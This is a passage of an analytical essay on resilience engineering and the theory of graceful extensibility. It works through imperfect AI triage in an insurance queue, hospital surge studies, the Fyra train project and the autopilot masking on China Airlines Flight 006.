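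More connections between units can help, up to a point. In *Suppressing cascades of load in interdependent networks*, Brummitt, D'Souza and Leicht (2011) simulated two networks that resembled neighbouring power grids. When they raised the share of units with a link to the other network from 0.05 to 7.5 per cent, the chance of a large cascade in one network fell by about 70 per cent. When they added more links, it rose again. Each link opened another path for trouble to spread from the other network, and it also added capacity, which let more load build up before a cascade began. The second effect need not occur in an insurance company, where training people to take other teams' cases does not bring in more cases. It could still occur if managers used the new flexibility to justify cutting staff.

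### When the machine misses hard cases

Everything above assumes that the machine recognises each hard case and hands it over, which real AI systems do not do reliably. Suppose it misses 40 per cent of them and settles them wrongly. During the storm, the two people then see 15 hard cases an hour instead of 25. They work at 94 per cent of capacity and appear to be coping, but ten wrong results an hour go out to customers. On a normal day they see six hard cases an hour and work at 37.5 per cent of capacity, while four wrong results an hour go out.

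The load on the two people during a storm stays at 94 per cent only because the machine misses some hard cases. If engineers improved the machine so that it caught every hard case, the load would rise to 156 per cent, more than the two people could handle. A manager who watched only the queue could mistake the improvement for a fault.

Some errors come back as complaints. Suppose that every wrong result eventually does, and that each complaint takes 15 minutes to put right. The normal load then rises from 37.5 to 87.5 per cent, and a long storm would push it to 219 per cent. Bartolucci and Vivo show that such rework can lengthen queues even when AI saves time on average. In their illustration, a task takes people one hour by hand and an average of 0.85 hours with AI, including checks and corrections. Most AI-assisted tasks need only a half-hour check, but a few return and take much longer.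 Because of this variation, tasks wait longer with AI unless the manual team would be running above about 76 per cent of its capacity.

People under pressure may also check less. In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, a reviewer weighs the harm an error would do against the delay each check causes for everyone else in the queue. The reviewer checks only drafts whose estimated chance of error exceeds a threshold, which rises as the queue gets more congested. In one calculation, the threshold rose from about 11 to 33 per cent as risky drafts became more common. The model requires only that attention is scarce, not that reviewers are careless, and it predicts that checking will be least thorough when the most drafts need it.

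The machine's rule for handing over cases can shift in the same way. Wang and Rachev (2026), in *Operating Imperfect AI*, derive the optimal rule for a system that gives each case a risk score and passes those above a threshold to people. As the queue lengthens, the threshold should rise so that the machine decides more cases by itself. When the machine becomes less reliable, the threshold should fall, provided the added harm from errors outweighs that from added crowding. These adjustments conflict in a storm, which both lengthens the queue and makes the machine less reliable.

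Adjusting the threshold works only up to a point. Wang and Rachev prove that if the hard cases people must see arrive faster, on average over time, than people can clear them, every rule produces either a queue that grows without end or too many unsafe decisions. In the insurance example, the limit is 16 hard cases an hour. A team that gets ten an hour in calm weather and 25 in storms exceeds that limit once storms take up more than 40 per cent of the time. The proof assumes that people always decide correctly and never tire, so the real limit is probably lower.

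### Volume and range

If the machine falls behind, the company can start more copies within minutes. Twice as many copies can settle twice as many ordinary cases. The 25 hard cases still go to the same two people, because every copy has the same competence envelope. Extra copies increase the machine's *volume* (the number of cases it can handle) but not its *range* (the kinds of case it can handle well).

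Having several copies try the same case is a partial exception. If a model solves a case on 10 per cent of its attempts, 20 independent attempts have an 88 per cent chance of including a correct answer, but a person or a program must then recognise it. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) shows that the share of problems with at least one correct attempt keeps rising until only those the model never solves are left. If the system instead returns its most frequent answer, accuracy levels off much earlier. On problems where the most frequent answer is wrong, more attempts make it more certain that the system will return that answer. Repetition therefore extends the system's range most where a reliable check exists, as with a mathematical proof that software can verify, but unusual insurance cases rarely have such a check.

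Adding different models to a group may help more than adding copies of the same one. In *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity*, Yang, Qu and colleagues (2026) tested groups of small language models on seven benchmarks and found that two agents with different configurations could match or beat 16 identical ones. But using different models does not guarantee a benefit. In *Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems*, Ganesh, Wilson and colleagues (2026) found that models from different families often shared the same blind spots.

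### When automation lowers the risk of saturation

The two-person team is fragile mostly because the company kept only two people. With a machine that recognises every hard case, each person can clear eight an hour, so five people saturate at 40 hard cases an hour. The original ten also saturated when 40 of the 100 cases were hard. Five people and a machine can therefore handle as large a change in the mix as ten people without one, and a far larger surge in volume. With six people and the machine, the company could handle more of both than it could with the original ten.

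Four people may be enough if 25 hard cases an hour is the worst the company expects. They would be busy 78 per cent of the time during a storm, and the average wait would be under five minutes. Three people would fall behind by one case an hour. But four people would be busy only 31 per cent of the time on a normal day, which looks wasteful to anyone who measures efficiency then. In Woods's terms, the company would be paying for extended adaptive capacity out of its everyday budget. It would also have to make sure that people who together see only ten hard cases an hour on a normal day keep the skill to handle 25.

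The number of people and the rule for handing over cases depend on each other, and *SARC* argues that they must be set together. If too few people are available, the options it gives include hiring more, changing the rule, or having the system refuse certain actions. *Design and Scheduling of an AI-based Queueing System* (2024) models content moderation, where an AI filter removes clear-cut posts before people see the rest. It calculates the filter setting and staffing level that minimise the combined cost of filtering, hiring, wrong decisions and delay. Such a calculation needs an accurate forecast of the mix of cases, and if it uses calm-weather data for the insurance company, it may well recommend two people.

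A machine with a wider competence envelope also helps. Suppose an improved version settles half of the hard cases correctly. During the storm the two people then get 12.5 cases an hour and run at 78 per cent of capacity. If the company then lets one of them go, the other runs at 62.5 per cent on normal days and 156 per cent in a storm, as the pair did before the improvement. The improvement also has to cover the cases that the storm brings. If it settles half of the usual ten but none of the 15 that come with the storm, the pair gets 20 cases an hour and runs at 125 per cent.

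Automation can bring an overloaded team back within its capacity. With eight people and no machine, the original 525 minutes of work would take 109 per cent of the team's capacity. Suppose each case that goes through an AI system takes one minute to check and has a 5 per cent chance of causing 30 minutes of rework, an average of 2.5 minutes of human time. According to a formula by Bartolucci and Vivo, sending just over 16 per cent of the cases through the system would bring the load below 100 per cent. If the chance of rework were 15 per cent, the average would be 5.5 minutes, longer than the 5.25 minutes a person needs to do a case by hand, so the system would make the overload worse however fast it was.

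Asking for help early is cheaper protection than extra staff, provided the neighbours have slack. If help takes an hour to arrive and the two people ask for it as soon as the storm begins, nine cases are waiting when it comes, and the five teams together can clear them in 36 minutes. If they ask three hours later, 36 cases are waiting, and clearing them takes almost two and a half hours. A second storm during that time would use up the remaining slack, and the backlog would stay.

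Asking for help earlier leads to more false alarms. An alarm that sounds when more than 16 hard cases arrive in an hour would detect the storm within its first hour 96 per cent of the time, and would sound by mistake about once in 37 normal hours. An alarm that sounds when more than eight arrive in half an hour would detect the storm within its first half hour 87 per cent of the time, but would sound by mistake about once every seven hours. Neighbours who respond to each false alarm lose some of their own time, and may become slower to respond. Both alarms count only the cases that the machine hands over, so neither can detect hard cases that the machine misses.

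## Field studies of people and organisations near their limits

Intensive care units are nearly full for much of the year. Chuang, Woods and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking preparedness planning in disaster emergency care*, describe four Taiwanese hospitals where patients filled 90 to 95 per cent of intensive care beds on average. Staff often have to move a patient out before admitting the next emergency, so researchers can watch people manage a shortage without waiting for a disaster.

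The theory of graceful extensibility grew partly out of field studies. Woods cites a study of intensive care by the physician Richard Cook (2006) and two studies of emergency departments, by Wears and colleagues (2008) and Stephens and colleagues (2015). Woods co-authored both emergency department studies, and Cook's appeared in a book by Woods and Hollnagel. The three studies show what the theory's terms mean in practice, but they are not independent tests of it.

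### Patients who can be moved

Cook's account centres on "bumpable", a word he heard intensive care staff use for a patient well enough to move to a less intensive ward if someone sicker needs the bed. In *Colliding Dilemmas*, a conference paper about hospital units that compete for beds, Stephens, Woods and colleagues add that staff pick out these patients in advance, and that this is a central task of the unit's "bedmeister".

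Imagine two units with 12 beds each, all full. Three patients in the first unit are bumpable, meaning that they could be moved to another ward to free a bed, and none in the second are. The first unit can therefore take three more emergencies and the second can take none, but an administrator who sees only the number of free beds can't tell the units apart. The first unit's capacity for maneuver depends on what the staff know about their patients and on another ward's willingness to receive them.

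A patient moved out of the unit too early may get worse and come back, which staff call a "bounceback", and the unit then has to find them a bed again.

Woods and Hollnagel explain why an interview alone would probably miss all this. Adaptations become routine, so the people who make them stop seeing them as unusual, and what people say they do usually differs from what an observer sees them do. Researchers therefore look for moments when beds, attention or time are about to run out, and these moments are heavily overrepresented in the resulting account. This is a sensible way to find out how staff cope, but it doesn't show how often they fail to.

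Studies of patient records can provide more evidence about outcomes. Penn Medicine, the University of Pennsylvania's health system, reported in 2013 that intensive care units discharged patients sooner when the units were busy. Those patients were no more likely to die in hospital, spent no longer there overall and were no less likely to go home eventually.

A second study followed patients who had deteriorated enough for staff to call the hospital's emergency team. Relias Media's *ICU Bed Availability Appears to Influence Goals of Care* reports that these patients were 33 per cent less likely to enter intensive care when it had no free beds than when it had more than two, though the margin of error included no difference. The evidence was clearer that, with no free beds, patients' goals of care were about 90 per cent more likely to be changed, for example from prolonging life to providing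 comfort. Between 32 and 35 per cent of patients died in hospital, with no clear link to the number of free beds.

Both studies support the theory's claim that units work differently near saturation. The reason mortality did not rise is less clear. Staff may be good at choosing who can do without intensive care, or the last few beds may make little difference to survival on any day. The second study also suggests a possible harm that death rates don't capture, since some families may have agreed to comfort care when intensive care was full but would have chosen otherwise on a quiet day.

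### Units that pass their shortage on

Emergency departments cannot easily control how many patients arrive. Woods reports that Wears and colleagues found general patterns in how departments adapt as the load changes, up to a mass casualty event. Miller and Xiao (2007) studied a trauma centre that was already at capacity, so their work is more about how staff keep going without slack than how they meet a surge.

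Stephens and colleagues studied how one hospital unit's adaptations affect neighbouring units. They looked at "boarding", in which an admitted patient stays in the emergency department because no ward has taken them. They sorted the ways units protect their capacity for maneuver into defensive, autonomous and cooperative strategies.

A defensive strategy takes capacity from somebody else. In one hospital, the intensive care unit delayed or refused patients from the emergency department until emergency staff had finished laboratory tests or intensive treatments. Stephens and colleagues suggest that a rule requiring one nurse for every intensive care patient may have prompted this. The rule protected patients in the unit but disadvantaged those waiting to enter it. Earlier research had found that critically ill patients do worse when their transfer to intensive care is late.

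Some emergency departments responded with similar tactics. One moved its admitted patients, without asking, into the corridors of the wards that had not yet accepted them. Departments can also turn ambulances away, but some regions forbid this because it sends the problem to other hospitals. Wards sometimes "hide" a bed by keeping a reservation they don't currently need.

An autonomous strategy creates capacity inside the unit. In one emergency department, many psychiatric patients stayed for a long time because budget cuts had left the psychiatric wards short of resources. The department set up a separate area where a single nurse could watch up to six of them, which eased the pressure on the department but not on the wards. It also relaxed its standards for discharging mental health patients at weekends, when insurance rules made admission difficult, so some of its extra capacity came from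 accepting more risk.

In the cooperative example, an emergency department gave up one of its five treatment areas for boarded patients, and the inpatient services agreed to staff it with their own nurses. Emergency staff regained the time they had spent on boarded patients, and the wards avoided a sudden shortage of beds. Each side had to give something up first, and they had to agree before the next crowded night.

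Stephens and colleagues expect defensive strategies at best to move a shortage around and at worst to reduce the hospital's total capacity. They allow for exceptions, and their own material includes a possible one. A study of the corridor tactic found that the patients whom staff had moved had no worse outcomes. A corridor upstairs may be no more dangerous than one in the emergency department, and sharing the discomfort may even encourage wards to find beds. The three categories are useful for showing who bears the burden of extra capacity, but they don't show whether patients end up better or worse off.

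### The Formosa Fun Coast explosion

On the evening of 27 June 2015, coloured cornstarch powder exploded at a water park party near Taipei and injured 499 people. Most had serious burns, which covered 44 per cent of the body on average. Within six hours the injured had reached 36 hospitals. Fifteen of them died, a remarkably low number by international comparison.

Chuang and colleagues studied four hospitals that had received many patients for their size. They reconstructed the night in 15-minute steps from admission records, interviewed 34 staff and compared what each hospital did.

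| Hospital | First burn patient | Burn patients received | Patients in emergency department before | Peak | Hours above normal capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mackay Memorial | 21:07 | 60 | 43 | 88 | 5 |
| Taipei Hospital | 22:04 | 30 | 17 | 35 | 3 |
| Wan Fang | 23:35 | 15 | 26 | 37 | 1.5 |
| Shuang Ho | 22:17 | 13 | 27 | 35 | 0.5 |

Mackay Memorial was the closest hospital to the park. Its emergency department had 32 beds and already held 43 patients when the first burn victims came in, 35 minutes after the explosion and before any clear news of it. Staff raised the alarm only after treating two severe cases. They inserted breathing tubes in 20 patients, ran short of portable ventilators and stretchers, and moved other patients aside a few at a time until the department was jammed. About 50 minutes after the first wave, a manager arrived and reorganised the whole space. A young doctor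 from another department guessed that burn ointment would run out next and ordered more before it did.

Taipei Hospital had no burn specialists and had never handled an incident involving more than 15 patients. Its vice president happened to see an early news report while away from the hospital and called in the emergency and surgical managers before any official request. The alarm went out before the first burn patient arrived. The head of surgery took charge, a nurse fetched ointment from her own intensive care unit, and allied hospitals sent supplies.

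Taipei Hospital had almost an hour more time than Mackay Memorial and half as many burn patients, so the comparison can't show that anticipation made the difference. Mackay Memorial's slower start may be due more to its distance from the park than to its readiness.

Wan Fang hospital prepared for the wrong event. Officials told it to expect many people with mild burns, arriving by bus, so staff turned the lobby into a treatment area. Fewer patients came than expected, they arrived by ambulance, and some had severe burns. Staff later moved the mildly injured back into the emergency department.

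Chuang and colleagues counted 19 kinds of adaptation across the hospitals, two of which they knew only from published reports. Most adaptations came from individual initiative and adjustments to ordinary protocols, and few from a practised disaster plan. Staff put off medical record-keeping and simplified the paperwork for transfers, and every hospital had duplicate or missing patient identities. These shortcuts were probably worthwhile for a few hours. In an emergency lasting weeks, incomplete records would start to cause errors, and Chuang and colleagues warn that exhausted staff might leave.

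The interviews and analysis took place between 2017 and 2018, at least 18 months after the explosion, when everybody knew the outcome had been good. Guesses that proved right, such as one doctor's about ointment, are easier to remember than orders for things nobody needed. The study is strong evidence that hospitals can stretch well beyond their plans, but much weaker evidence about which of the 19 adaptations saved lives or how a planner could have predicted which hospitals would manage them.

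### Three patterns of breakdown

The theory's three patterns of breakdown, in which systems fail to stretch, come from earlier work by Woods and Matthieu Branlat (2011), who illustrated them with urban firefighting. A fire commander has limited crews, incomplete information and a problem that grows while the crews work on it.

Decompensation starts with a period in which the response works. As a fire spreads, the commander keeps sending in more crews, and the fire stays under control. Anyone watching the flames sees a steady situation, although fewer and fewer crews are standing by. Eventually all of them are busy. When the next demand comes, perhaps a firefighter who needs rescuing or smoke on another floor, no crew is free to respond, and the commander loses control much faster than the fire itself has changed. The shrinking reserve can be even harder to see when a machine does the compensating.

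Woods's rule that commanders should call for help before they are sure they need it guards against decompensation. In the slides for *Releasing the Adaptive Power of Human Systems*, Woods also advises them to keep enough in reserve to avoid "all hands" situations, in which every crew is committed.

A simple example, which is not Woods's, shows why. Suppose a fire needs one crew at first and twice as many every ten minutes until the crews get ahead of it. Four crews are at the scene, and others take ten minutes to arrive. After 20 minutes all four are working, and the commander knows they need help. If the commander calls now, help comes at 30 minutes, when the fire needs eight crews. To have help at 20 minutes, the commander must call at ten minutes, while two crews are still idle.

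The reserve R has to cover the growth in demand while help is on its way:

R = D(t + d) − D(t)

Here D(t) is the number of crews the fire needs at time t, and d is how long help takes to arrive. The commander in the example needs a reserve of two crews at 10 minutes and four at 20. A reserve that was generous at the start is soon too small, so a commander who uses part of it has to replace that part at once and usually add more. A commander needs a larger reserve when help is slow or the fire grows fast. If help were very close, the commander could safely wait much longer.

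Real commanders don't know D in advance, so they have to summon crews based on a forecast. Some of those crews will turn out to be unnecessary, as Wan Fang's lobby did.

People also delay for reasons unrelated to forecasting. In *On adaptive capacity in incident response*, Allspaw, Long and Cook (2021) say more about the technical organisation from Cook and Long's study. After a run of overlapping failures wore out its engineers, eight experienced staff formed a support group, with one on call each week. Engineers handling a failure still called the group late or not at all. Some were too absorbed in the problem to think of calling, and others were overconfident that they could solve it alone. A member of the group then wrote a program that automatically summoned the on-call expert when a failure was long or severe enough.

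The program took the decision away from the person with the least attention to spare. Keeping the reserve was harder. An expert's own team had the same workload during the expert's week on call. Experts gradually left the reserve, and those who stayed were on call more often. The company had to train replacements, pay extra, count the work towards promotion and limit how long anyone served. A reserve like this can shrink through ordinary staff turnover, without anyone deciding to cut it.

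In the second pattern, working at cross-purposes, two or more units each respond sensibly to what they can see but together make the situation worse. For example, one fire crew breaks windows to clear smoke from a stairwell, and the fresh air feeds the fire that another crew is fighting inside. The second crew then needs more water and more people, which leaves fewer for the stairwell, so the first crew breaks more windows. The struggle over hospital beds develops in the same way when an intensive care unit delays a patient, the emergency department fills up, and staff there turn ambulances away.

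The third pattern is getting stuck in outdated behaviour. People come to rely on a method that has worked repeatedly. Conditions then change, but the early signs are ambiguous and easy to explain away, especially under pressure to get the job done. Crews that have put out many apartment fires from inside may continue to do so in a building whose floors are weakening. The method seems to need only a little more effort, so they try harder when they should ask whether it still suits the building.

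Woods matches each pattern with a skill that offsets it: anticipation for decompensation, synchronising across roles and levels for working at cross-purposes, and learning before a collapse for outdated behaviour. The patterns often occur together. For example, a commander committed to an outdated plan will also be slow to call for help. An investigator can therefore find more than one pattern in most large failures, which makes the patterns useful for organising an account of a failure but hard to test.

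### The Fyra high-speed train

Moerman, Schraagen and colleagues (2021), in *Graceful extensibility in asset management*, describe their work as a first attempt to assess the theory empirically. They studied the Fyra V250, a high-speed train meant to connect the Netherlands and Belgium. The project took more than 11 years. Only one manufacturer was left by the end of the tender, and the railway operators gave it a turnkey contract, making it responsible for both design and construction. The contract moved the risk to the manufacturer but left the operators with little chance to follow the trains' development. The trains also depended on a new European signalling and safety system whose specifications kept changing.

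The manufacturer delivered the trains five years late. The Dutch authorising body inspected none of them itself and relied on another body that had not inspected all of them. Passenger service began on 9 December 2012, in winter, despite technical faults during trial runs. On 17 January 2013, after further breakdowns and after ice had torn a base plate from one train, the operators withdrew the whole fleet. They had no fallback ready, and the older rail service on the route had already ended.

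Moerman and colleagues compared this history with the theory using pattern matching. In this method, researchers first write down what the theory predicts, then describe what happened in the case and check whether the two agree. They marked 430 relevant passages in reports, internal memos, videos and other records, and kept 176 for closer analysis. They divided Woods's ten statements into 24 sub-patterns and found a match for 21.

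The failures resemble all three of Woods's patterns. New problems arose faster than old ones were solved. The manufacturer chose designs that suited its own work but made maintenance and operation harder, and it did not share all it knew about defects. Staff relied on workarounds that nobody managed well, so old faults kept returning. Many people involved also believed that "everything becomes fluid under pressure", meaning that obstacles would give way once a deadline was near.

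Two of the three misses concerned capacity for maneuver. Nobody on the project recognised it as a quantity or judged risk by comparing remaining capacity with coming demands. Moerman and colleagues find this understandable, since no measure of it exists. They still recommend that organisations use it as a performance indicator, which would require developing a measure first. The third miss was the distinction between base and extended adaptive capacity, for which the case provided no evidence.

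The score of 21 out of 24 is less impressive than it sounds because Moerman and colleagues counted matches inconsistently. For several statements, they counted a match when the case showed a need for something, even though the people involved had not done it. The operators and the manufacturer coordinated badly and misunderstood one another, and the researchers took this as support for the statements that units need to coordinate and to compare perspectives. Good coordination would presumably have counted as a match as well. But they counted capacity for maneuver as a miss because nobody in the case had recognised it. A consistent rule would have either raised or lowered the score.

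The study marks as "observed" the idea that staying in control means managing the risk of saturation, but this match is doubtful. According to the study's own detailed notes, the researchers found traditional risk management, which does not reflect the risk of saturation as the theory proposes it. The support is also uneven. Only 2 per cent of the 176 passages (three or four) concerned the first statement, and another 2 per cent concerned the eighth.

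Moerman and colleagues also acknowledge that only one researcher coded the material, although the railway company reviewed the coding, and that they did not compare the case with any rival theory. Many of the same passages would fit a simpler explanation, that the operators signed a poor contract for an unfinished train and were too optimistic about the date.

The choice of case is the study's main limitation. Moerman and colleagues selected the Fyra as an example of failed adaptability, and a parliamentary inquiry had already searched the records for mistakes. Optimistic schedules, conflicting interests and late fixes may be just as common in projects that deliver good trains. To find out, researchers would have to code a successful introduction in the same way, preferably without knowing the outcome. If that project also matched 21 of the 24 sub-patterns, the score would not help explain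 why the Fyra failed.

### Whether the theory could fail a test

These problems lead to a more serious criticism, that the theory can explain any outcome once it is known. Under the theory, a hospital that copes with a surge had graceful extensibility and one that collapses was brittle. The theory also allows for neighbouring units to extend each other's capacity by helping or constrict it by refusing. In the studies of full intensive care units, stable death rates fit the idea that staff stretched successfully, but a jump in deaths would have fitted just as well, as a sign of saturation.

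According to Woods (2018), a unit's adaptive capacity exists before any event that requires it. Researchers could therefore assess that capacity on a quiet day, by studying how staff catch small surprises, and write down how they expect the unit to handle a large one before it happens. Assessing capacity first, independently of the outcome, would avoid the circular reasoning of inferring capacity from an outcome and then using it to explain that outcome.

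In *Measurement of resilience potential*, Chuang, Ou and colleagues (2020) adapted Hollnagel's set of questions for emergency departments, then tested and revised them until they judged the questions valid enough to use. It is harder to show that departments with high scores later cope better than those with low scores.

Taipei Hospital is an example of how difficult this may be. An assessor who visited in May 2015 to judge its readiness for a burn disaster would have found no burn specialists, little experience of burn care and the smallest emergency department of the four. The strengths that mattered in June were a vice president who acted on a news report and staff who felt free to borrow ointment from each other. A list of equipment and specialists would have included neither. An unannounced exercise might have revealed them, but exercises test only the surprises their designers can think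 of.

Later field studies have mostly added cases. In *Adaptation Patterns to Cope with Burn Mass Casualty Incidents*, Chuang, Woods and Hou used evidence from the same night to sort the responses of two of the Formosa hospitals into nine patterns. *Paediatric mass casualty response through the lens of Functional Resonance Analytical Methodology* describes successful adaptations at a children's trauma centre near the Manchester Arena after the 2017 bombing there. More cases make it less likely that this kind of improvisation is peculiar to Taiwan, but they don't answer the charge of hindsight, because in each one the researchers knew the outcome before they began.

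A testable prediction would have to specify the measure, the load and the outcome in advance. Before winter, researchers could record for 40 hospitals how many intensive care patients are bumpable on a typical day, how long extra staff take to arrive, and how often neighbouring units have lent beds or nurses. After the winter, they would compare hospitals that had faced surges of similar size. If these figures predicted delays and deaths no better than bed occupancy does, capacity for maneuver would have added no predictive value in the setting where the idea fits best.

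The firefighting rule is even easier to test. Among fires that grow equally fast, commanders who call for help while they still have spare crews should lose control less often than those who wait. Dispatch records include the times of these calls, but researchers would have to account for commanders calling earlier for fires that look worse. The rule would be wrong if the timing of calls made no difference even when help was far away.

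Stephens and colleagues ask whether sudden demand pushes units towards defensive or autonomous strategies, and whether agreements with fixed triggers could prevent this. A group of hospitals could test this by introducing such agreements in a randomly chosen half of their units and counting refused transfers and hidden beds during the next surge. If the agreements made no difference, this would undermine the claim that arranging help in advance makes neighbours more likely to give it.

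Tests like these could disprove claims that might lead a manager to spend money, for example on a reserve or a shared ward. They all depend on a measure of remaining capacity that somebody can read before that capacity runs out.

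## Accident reports in which automation hid an approaching limit

Airliners carry flight recorders that log how far the controls have moved, so after an accident investigators can often work out how much capacity an automatic system had left at each moment. Nobody could do this for the hospitals or the Fyra. Recordings from one flight in 1985 show that the autopilot used all its capacity while the aircraft stayed almost level.

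### How compensation hides a disturbance

An autopilot has limited *authority*, meaning that it can move the controls only so far. Let d be the size of a disturbance, u the autopilot's correction and U its authority. The crew sees only the remaining error, e:

e = d − u, where u cannot exceed U

As long as the disturbance d is smaller than U, the correction u matches it and the error stays near zero. A crew that watches only the error cannot tell whether the autopilot is using 10 per cent of its authority or 95 per cent. Suppose the disturbance grows from zero by one unit a second and U is 20. The flight looks normal for 20 seconds, while the autopilot's capacity for maneuver, U − u, shrinks steadily to zero. Then an error appears and grows as fast as the disturbance, because the autopilot cannot correct any further.

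This pattern is a form of decompensation in which automation compensates for a growing disturbance until it can no longer keep up. The person who takes over then has a harder job than they would have had at the start, because the disturbance is larger and there is less time to find its cause. Switching off the autopilot can also remove its correction, leaving the pilot to deal with the whole disturbance at once.

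### China Airlines Flight 006

On 19 February 1985, a China Airlines Boeing 747SP was flying from Taipei to Los Angeles at 41,000 feet with 274 people on board. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed what happened next in its *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986).

One automatic system was adjusting engine power and holding the altitude, while the autopilot controlled the aircraft's roll. In light turbulence the first system cut the power and then, at 10:11:10, began to raise it again. Three engines responded, but the outer engine on the right wing stayed at low power and went out about 90 seconds later.

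An aircraft turns and rolls to the right when it has more thrust on the left than on the right. Pilots correct this mainly with the rudder, but this autopilot could use only the movable surfaces on the wings. It could move them no further than a pilot would by turning the control wheel 22.9 degrees.

| Time | Wheel turned left | Autopilot's authority left | Bank | Airspeed, knots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
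| 10:12:30 | 7° | 69% | 2° left | 250 |
| 10:13:10 | 20° | 13% | 3° left | 243 |
| 10:13:43 | 22.9° | none | 3° left | about 235 |
| 10:13:58 | about 23° | none | level | about 232 |
| 10:14:33 | about 22° | almost none | 23° right | 225 |
| 10:14:50 | 20° | captain disconnects | 64° right | 221 |

The aircraft held its altitude and banked no more than about three degrees until the autopilot reached its limit. Just over a minute later, it was banked 64 degrees in the opposite direction.

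The correction also used up the autopilot's capacity faster. Without rudder, the aircraft slipped sideways, which added drag and slowed it. The force from the control surfaces on the wings varies roughly with the square of the speed, so it fell by about a fifth as the aircraft slowed from 251 to 225 knots. The autopilot then had to turn the wheel further to get the same effect. The aircraft was also 4,000 feet above its normal three-engine cruising altitude.

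The captain reasonably concentrated on the falling speed, which was a real danger, but this drew his attention away from the roll. The heading had changed by only about four degrees in nearly three minutes, and at first the attitude indicator looked almost normal. The clearest sign of trouble was the control wheel, which had turned steadily to the left. The captain did not routinely check its position, and his hands were not on it.

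He disconnected the autopilot to lower the nose faster. Within four seconds the wheel had swung back to the centre, removing the correction, and ten seconds after the disconnection it was 59 degrees to the right, the wrong way. As the aircraft fell into cloud, the pilots decided that their attitude instruments had failed. The aircraft rolled almost all the way round and dropped 10,000 feet in 33 seconds. The crew regained full control only at about 9,500 feet, after seeing the horizon again. Large parts of the tail had broken off, but only two people had serious injuries.

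The NTSB named the captain's preoccupation with the engine and his failure to monitor his instruments as the probable cause, and his over-reliance on the autopilot as a contributing factor. It also concluded that the autopilot had "effectively masked the approaching onset of the loss of control". Boeing's training manual told pilots to trim the rudder until the wheel was roughly centred, and the rudder was powerful enough to do this. The autopilot had therefore reached its limit at 10:13:43, but the aircraft and its crew together still had capacity to spare. In the theory's terms, the captain was a neighbour who could have helped but did not know that the autopilot needed help, so the NTSB's findings about him and the autopilot are compatible. The same engine had lost power on two flights in the previous four days, and both crews had restarted it at a lower altitude.

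An alarm set at 20 degrees would have sounded about 33 seconds before the autopilot reached its limit and 100 seconds before the captain took over. He might still have ignored it, since crews do not always act on a limit they can see. The NTSB cited two other accidents, at Boston in 1982 and New York in 1984, in which crews kept using an automatic throttle even though their instruments showed that they were approaching the runway much too fast. Both aircraft ran off the end of the runway.

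The evidence about what the captain was attending to is weaker than the evidence about the controls. The cockpit voice recorder kept only the last 30 minutes and had recorded over the accident by the time the aircraft landed, so investigators relied on the crew's memories, some of which were wrong. The flight engineer believed the other three engines had also failed, but the data showed they had kept running. The NTSB decided that fatigue did not explain the captain's errors, although it was after two in the morning in Taipei. It is hard to see how investigators could have separated the effects of fatigue from those of distraction.

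### Eighteen cases with more automation

Rayo and colleagues re-analysed eighteen aviation incidents and accidents in *How Automation Behaviors Helped and Hindered Abnormal Operations* (2025). Woods summarised their findings in *When AI Agents Misbehave and Fail to Coordinate*, the slides for a talk in December 2025. For each event, the researchers used automation-centred process tracing to examine how mismatches developed between the people's roles, the machines' roles and the actual situation, and how people resolved them. This method puts the behaviour of the automation first, whereas the NTSB's analysis of Flight 006 focuses mostly on what each crew member did. Woods's summary does not list the cases or explain how the researchers chose them.

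One finding is that an automated system can hide another system's fault by compensating for it, and can thereby put the aircraft in an unusual state that is harder for the crew to recover from. For example, a faulty sensor might make the automatic throttle reduce power. The autopilot then raises the nose to hold altitude. The altitude stays correct, but the aircraft is slowing down and will eventually stall. A pilot who takes over at that point has a slow, nose-high aircraft and no obvious explanation for it.

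Rayo and colleagues also found that links between systems can turn a designed backup into a single point of failure. To use invented figures, if an aircraft has two altitude sensors that fail independently, each on one flight in 10,000, both fail on one flight in 100 million. If both readings pass through the same computer, and it corrupts them on one flight in a million, losing both becomes about a hundred times more likely, even though the aircraft still has two working sensors. Such links are harder to notice in more complicated automation.

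Safeguards can fail too. If an automatic monitor misses a fault, the crew may take longer to diagnose it, and a false alarm can prompt them to do the wrong thing. With too many alerts, they may overlook the one that matters. Each extra monitor also gives people one more machine to watch.

The crews often solved the problem by reconfiguring the automation, for instance by turning part of it off. To do that, they needed to know which system controlled what, but this was sometimes unclear or had changed without a clear signal. Difficulty reconfiguring the automation could lead to "bumpy, large, and late transfers of control". This happened on Flight 006 when the control wheel swung back to the centre.

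The summary lists six findings with sixteen sub-findings, and all but one of these 22 statements use the word "can". A few well-documented cases are enough to support a claim that something can happen, but not to estimate how often it does. Despite the study's title, all the findings are about problems, and none describes automation that helped.

### What a set of accidents leaves out

Suppose that on 1,000 flights an autopilot comes close to its limit without the crew noticing at first. On 990 of them somebody sees the problem, and the other ten end in accidents. A researcher who reads the ten accident reports will find hidden compensation in every one and learn nothing about the other 990 flights. Accidents that automation prevented leave no reports either. The Flight Safety Foundation wrote in an editorial that probably nobody will ever know how many lives automation has saved.

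Flight 006 also includes a small example of automation working properly. After the dive, the autopilot flew the damaged aircraft down towards San Francisco until the crew disengaged it at 2,500 feet. AIN, an aviation news service, reported that Garmin Autoland, a system that can land an aircraft by itself, was activated in service for the first time after a pressurisation problem in December 2025.

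Airline deaths and fatal accidents have fallen sharply as automation has spread. The journalist David Learmount, in *Forty-five years of airline safety analysis*, counted 2,230 deaths in 41 fatal accidents in 1985 and 420 deaths in 11 in 2025. Flight 006 is not among the 1985 accidents because nobody died. The comparison exaggerates the trend somewhat, since 1985 was the worst year on record for deaths. It also doesn't show how much of the fall is due to automation, because engines, training and air traffic control changed too. Still, it would be hard to argue from these figures that automation has made flying more dangerous overall.

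Crashes related to automation make up a growing share of the few that still happen, according to Insurance Journal (2018), but automation could still be making flying safer. If accidents fell from 100 a year, ten of them involving automation, to 20 a year, eight of them involving automation, its share would rise from 10 to 40 per cent even though accidents involving automation had also fallen. The FAA estimates that automation is in use for 90 per cent of flight time, according to *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards*, a US government audit. Finding that the autopilot was on before an accident is therefore weak evidence that it played a part.

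*A comparison of automation and mechanical related accidents in air carrier operations* (2002) used US accident records from 1983 to 1999 to measure directly how much automation problems contributed to total accidents. Their contribution was not statistically significant, while that of mechanical problems was. This is weak evidence that automation problems were unimportant, because the study covered only 16 years and a small effect would be hard to detect. The result also depends on how investigators classify accidents, since a researcher could easily put Flight 006, for example, under pilot error.

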